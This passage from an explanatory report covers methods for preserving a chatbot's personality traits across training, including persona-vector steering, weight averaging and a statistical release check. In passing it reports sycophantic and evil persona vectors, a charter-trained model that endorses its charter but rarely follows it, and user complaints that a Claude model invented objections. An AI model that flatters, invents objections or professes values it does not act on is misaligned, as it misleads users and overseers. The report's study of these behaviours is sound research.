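quality + (distance from the most similar of the other five, if quality passes a threshold) − penalties

The threshold depends on how well the original model answers the same prompt, so gibberish gets no credit for being unusual. The penalties apply to tricks such as padding or switching language.

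When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different ones, compared with 18 for the Qwen model it started from. On open-ended tasks, its average diversity score was 0.482, against 0.274 for the best version of an earlier method. Training requires six answers per prompt and a reward model to judge them. The user gets the variety only by asking for several roles. Without a role number, the model is meant to answer as it normally would.

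That last feature is useful for factual questions, but it means MoDA doesn't protect the default persona. It could even work against a trait in the numbered roles. If all six answers are drily funny, the shared humour doesn't set them apart, and a role that drops it may earn more reward.

### Averaging past versions

A developer can also use the parameters of earlier models as an anchor. For each new round of repeated DPO, *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) uses a weighted average of all the versions so far as the reference model, instead of only the latest version. Fu and Xue choose the weights by how well the averaged model fits the preference data, and add a term that stops one version from taking nearly all the weight.

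In a three-round test on a Llama model with three billion parameters, with 10% of the preference labels deliberately reversed, ordinary repeated DPO performed best in round 2 and got worse in round 3. With averaging, an AI judge preferred the final model's answers to the SFT model's 68.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when the weights could settle on a single version. The developer has to keep every version and fit new weights each round.

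Fu and Xue didn't measure any trait, but the kettle arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the reference is an equal average of all past versions, measured in log odds, humour falls from 30% to 13.6%, 8.7% and 6.4% over three rounds, compared with 2.1% after three rounds of full resets. The loss is slower than with full resets but continues, as it does with Meta's running average. Fu and Xue's learned weighting could also speed up the loss of an unpopular trait, because it gives more weight to versions that fit people's preferences, and those may be the versions that joke least.

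### Steering during training

In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues asked a model the same questions under instructions that called for a trait and under instructions that discouraged it. The trait's vector is the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two conditions. Adding the vector to that activity as the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A developer can also track activity along the vector to see whether training is changing the trait.

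Their less obvious idea was to add the vector of an unwanted trait during training. For example, if the new data contains a lot of flattery, adding the sycophancy vector already makes the model flatter people, so training changes the parameters little in that direction. The developer then removes the vector, and most of the flattery goes with it. In tests with evil, sycophantic and fact-inventing behaviour, this limited how much of the trait the models picked up, with little loss of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector after training also worked, but harmed the models' abilities more.

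By the same logic, a developer could protect dry humour by subtracting its vector while training on plain answers. The subtraction would make the model write plainly during training, and the humour should return once the subtraction stopped. The experiments covered only unwanted traits, so this is speculation. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which traits are at risk and to have a good vector for each.

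*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors taken from early in Olmo 3's pretraining still steered the finished Instruct model, so a developer might be able to reuse one across updates. But a vector can keep working even when the trait itself has weakened. In the same study, the traits became weaker over the later training, mostly at the DPO stage, though one of them was evil, which training is supposed to weaken.

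### A release check

Whichever method a developer uses, it needs to check whether the trait survived. For example, it could collect one answer to each of 200 fixed prompts from both the old and new models, then have the same AI judge score all the answers for dry humour without knowing which model wrote them. If a joke scores 8 and a plain answer scores 0, a model that jokes in 30% of its answers averages 2.4.

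The developer first needs to measure how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed, which it can do by running the old model twice. If each joke occurs by chance, the difference between two scores for the same prompt has a standard deviation of about 5.2. Over 200 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 5.2 / √200, or about 0.37. A threshold of twice that, 0.73, would raise a false alarm about a lost trait about one time in 40. An inconsistent judge would add noise and raise the threshold.

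| Humorous answers in the new model | Average score | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.16 | 0.24 | within the noise |
| 20% | 1.60 | 0.80 | investigate |
| 13.6% | 1.09 | 1.31 | investigate |

The number of prompts matters a lot. Roe and colleagues used 12 questions per trait and say they would have used more questions, more answers to each and a stronger judge if they had had more computing power. With 12 prompts and one answer each, the threshold in this example would be 3.0, so a model could lose all its jokes without failing.

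The developer should compare every release with the version whose character it originally approved, as well as with the previous release. Four updates that each lower the score by 0.2 would all pass when compared only with the release before, but together they would reduce the share of answers with humour from 30% to 20%. When a release fails, checks after each training stage, like Meta's, can help locate the cause.

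The prompts also have to give the model a reason to act against the trait. Of Baines and colleagues' two charter-trained models, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, yet both described and endorsed it about equally in conversation. Asking a chatbot whether it values candour would be just as uninformative. The researchers learned more by varying the price difference between the charter's choice and the cheapest option. As the difference grew, the model that had seen contrary examples abandoned the charter more often, while the other hardly changed. A similar test for candour could present the same flawed business plan from a series of users, each prouder of it than the last.

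The check should also include longer conversations. The classifier that Maiya and colleagues used to recognise personas in follow-up answers could assess these without a judge rating how funny each answer is. Variety should still be measured separately, because a trait score doesn't measure whether every joke is the same.

### When users are right to object

A protected trait may itself be a fault. Some people who complained about Claude Opus 4.8 said that it invented objections. If they were right, a check that protected its willingness to disagree would have protected a fault. Replay can preserve faults too. In *Alignment by Socialization*, a network that had task-only training first and replayed everything still broke the norms about 10% of the time after 20,000 further rounds of learning from people.

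For some traits, the developer can check whether users' objections are justified. To check candor, it could ask experts whether each of 100 caveats that users disliked points to a real flaw. If 80 do, users are mostly objecting to accurate bad news, and there is a good case for keeping the trait despite their ratings. If only 20 do, the model isn't being candid, and the low ratings reflect a problem that the trait score missed. To test for sycophancy, the developer could check whether advice that users liked turned out to be good.

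Humour is harder to protect, because no expert can show that someone is wrong to find a joke annoying. If most users would rather not have the jokes, the developer's only reason to keep them is that it wants a chatbot with that character, and it should expect some users to leave. A setting that lets users turn the jokes off avoids much of this conflict. The developer would still have to run the release check under every setting, because a habit rewarded under one setting can spread to the others, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.
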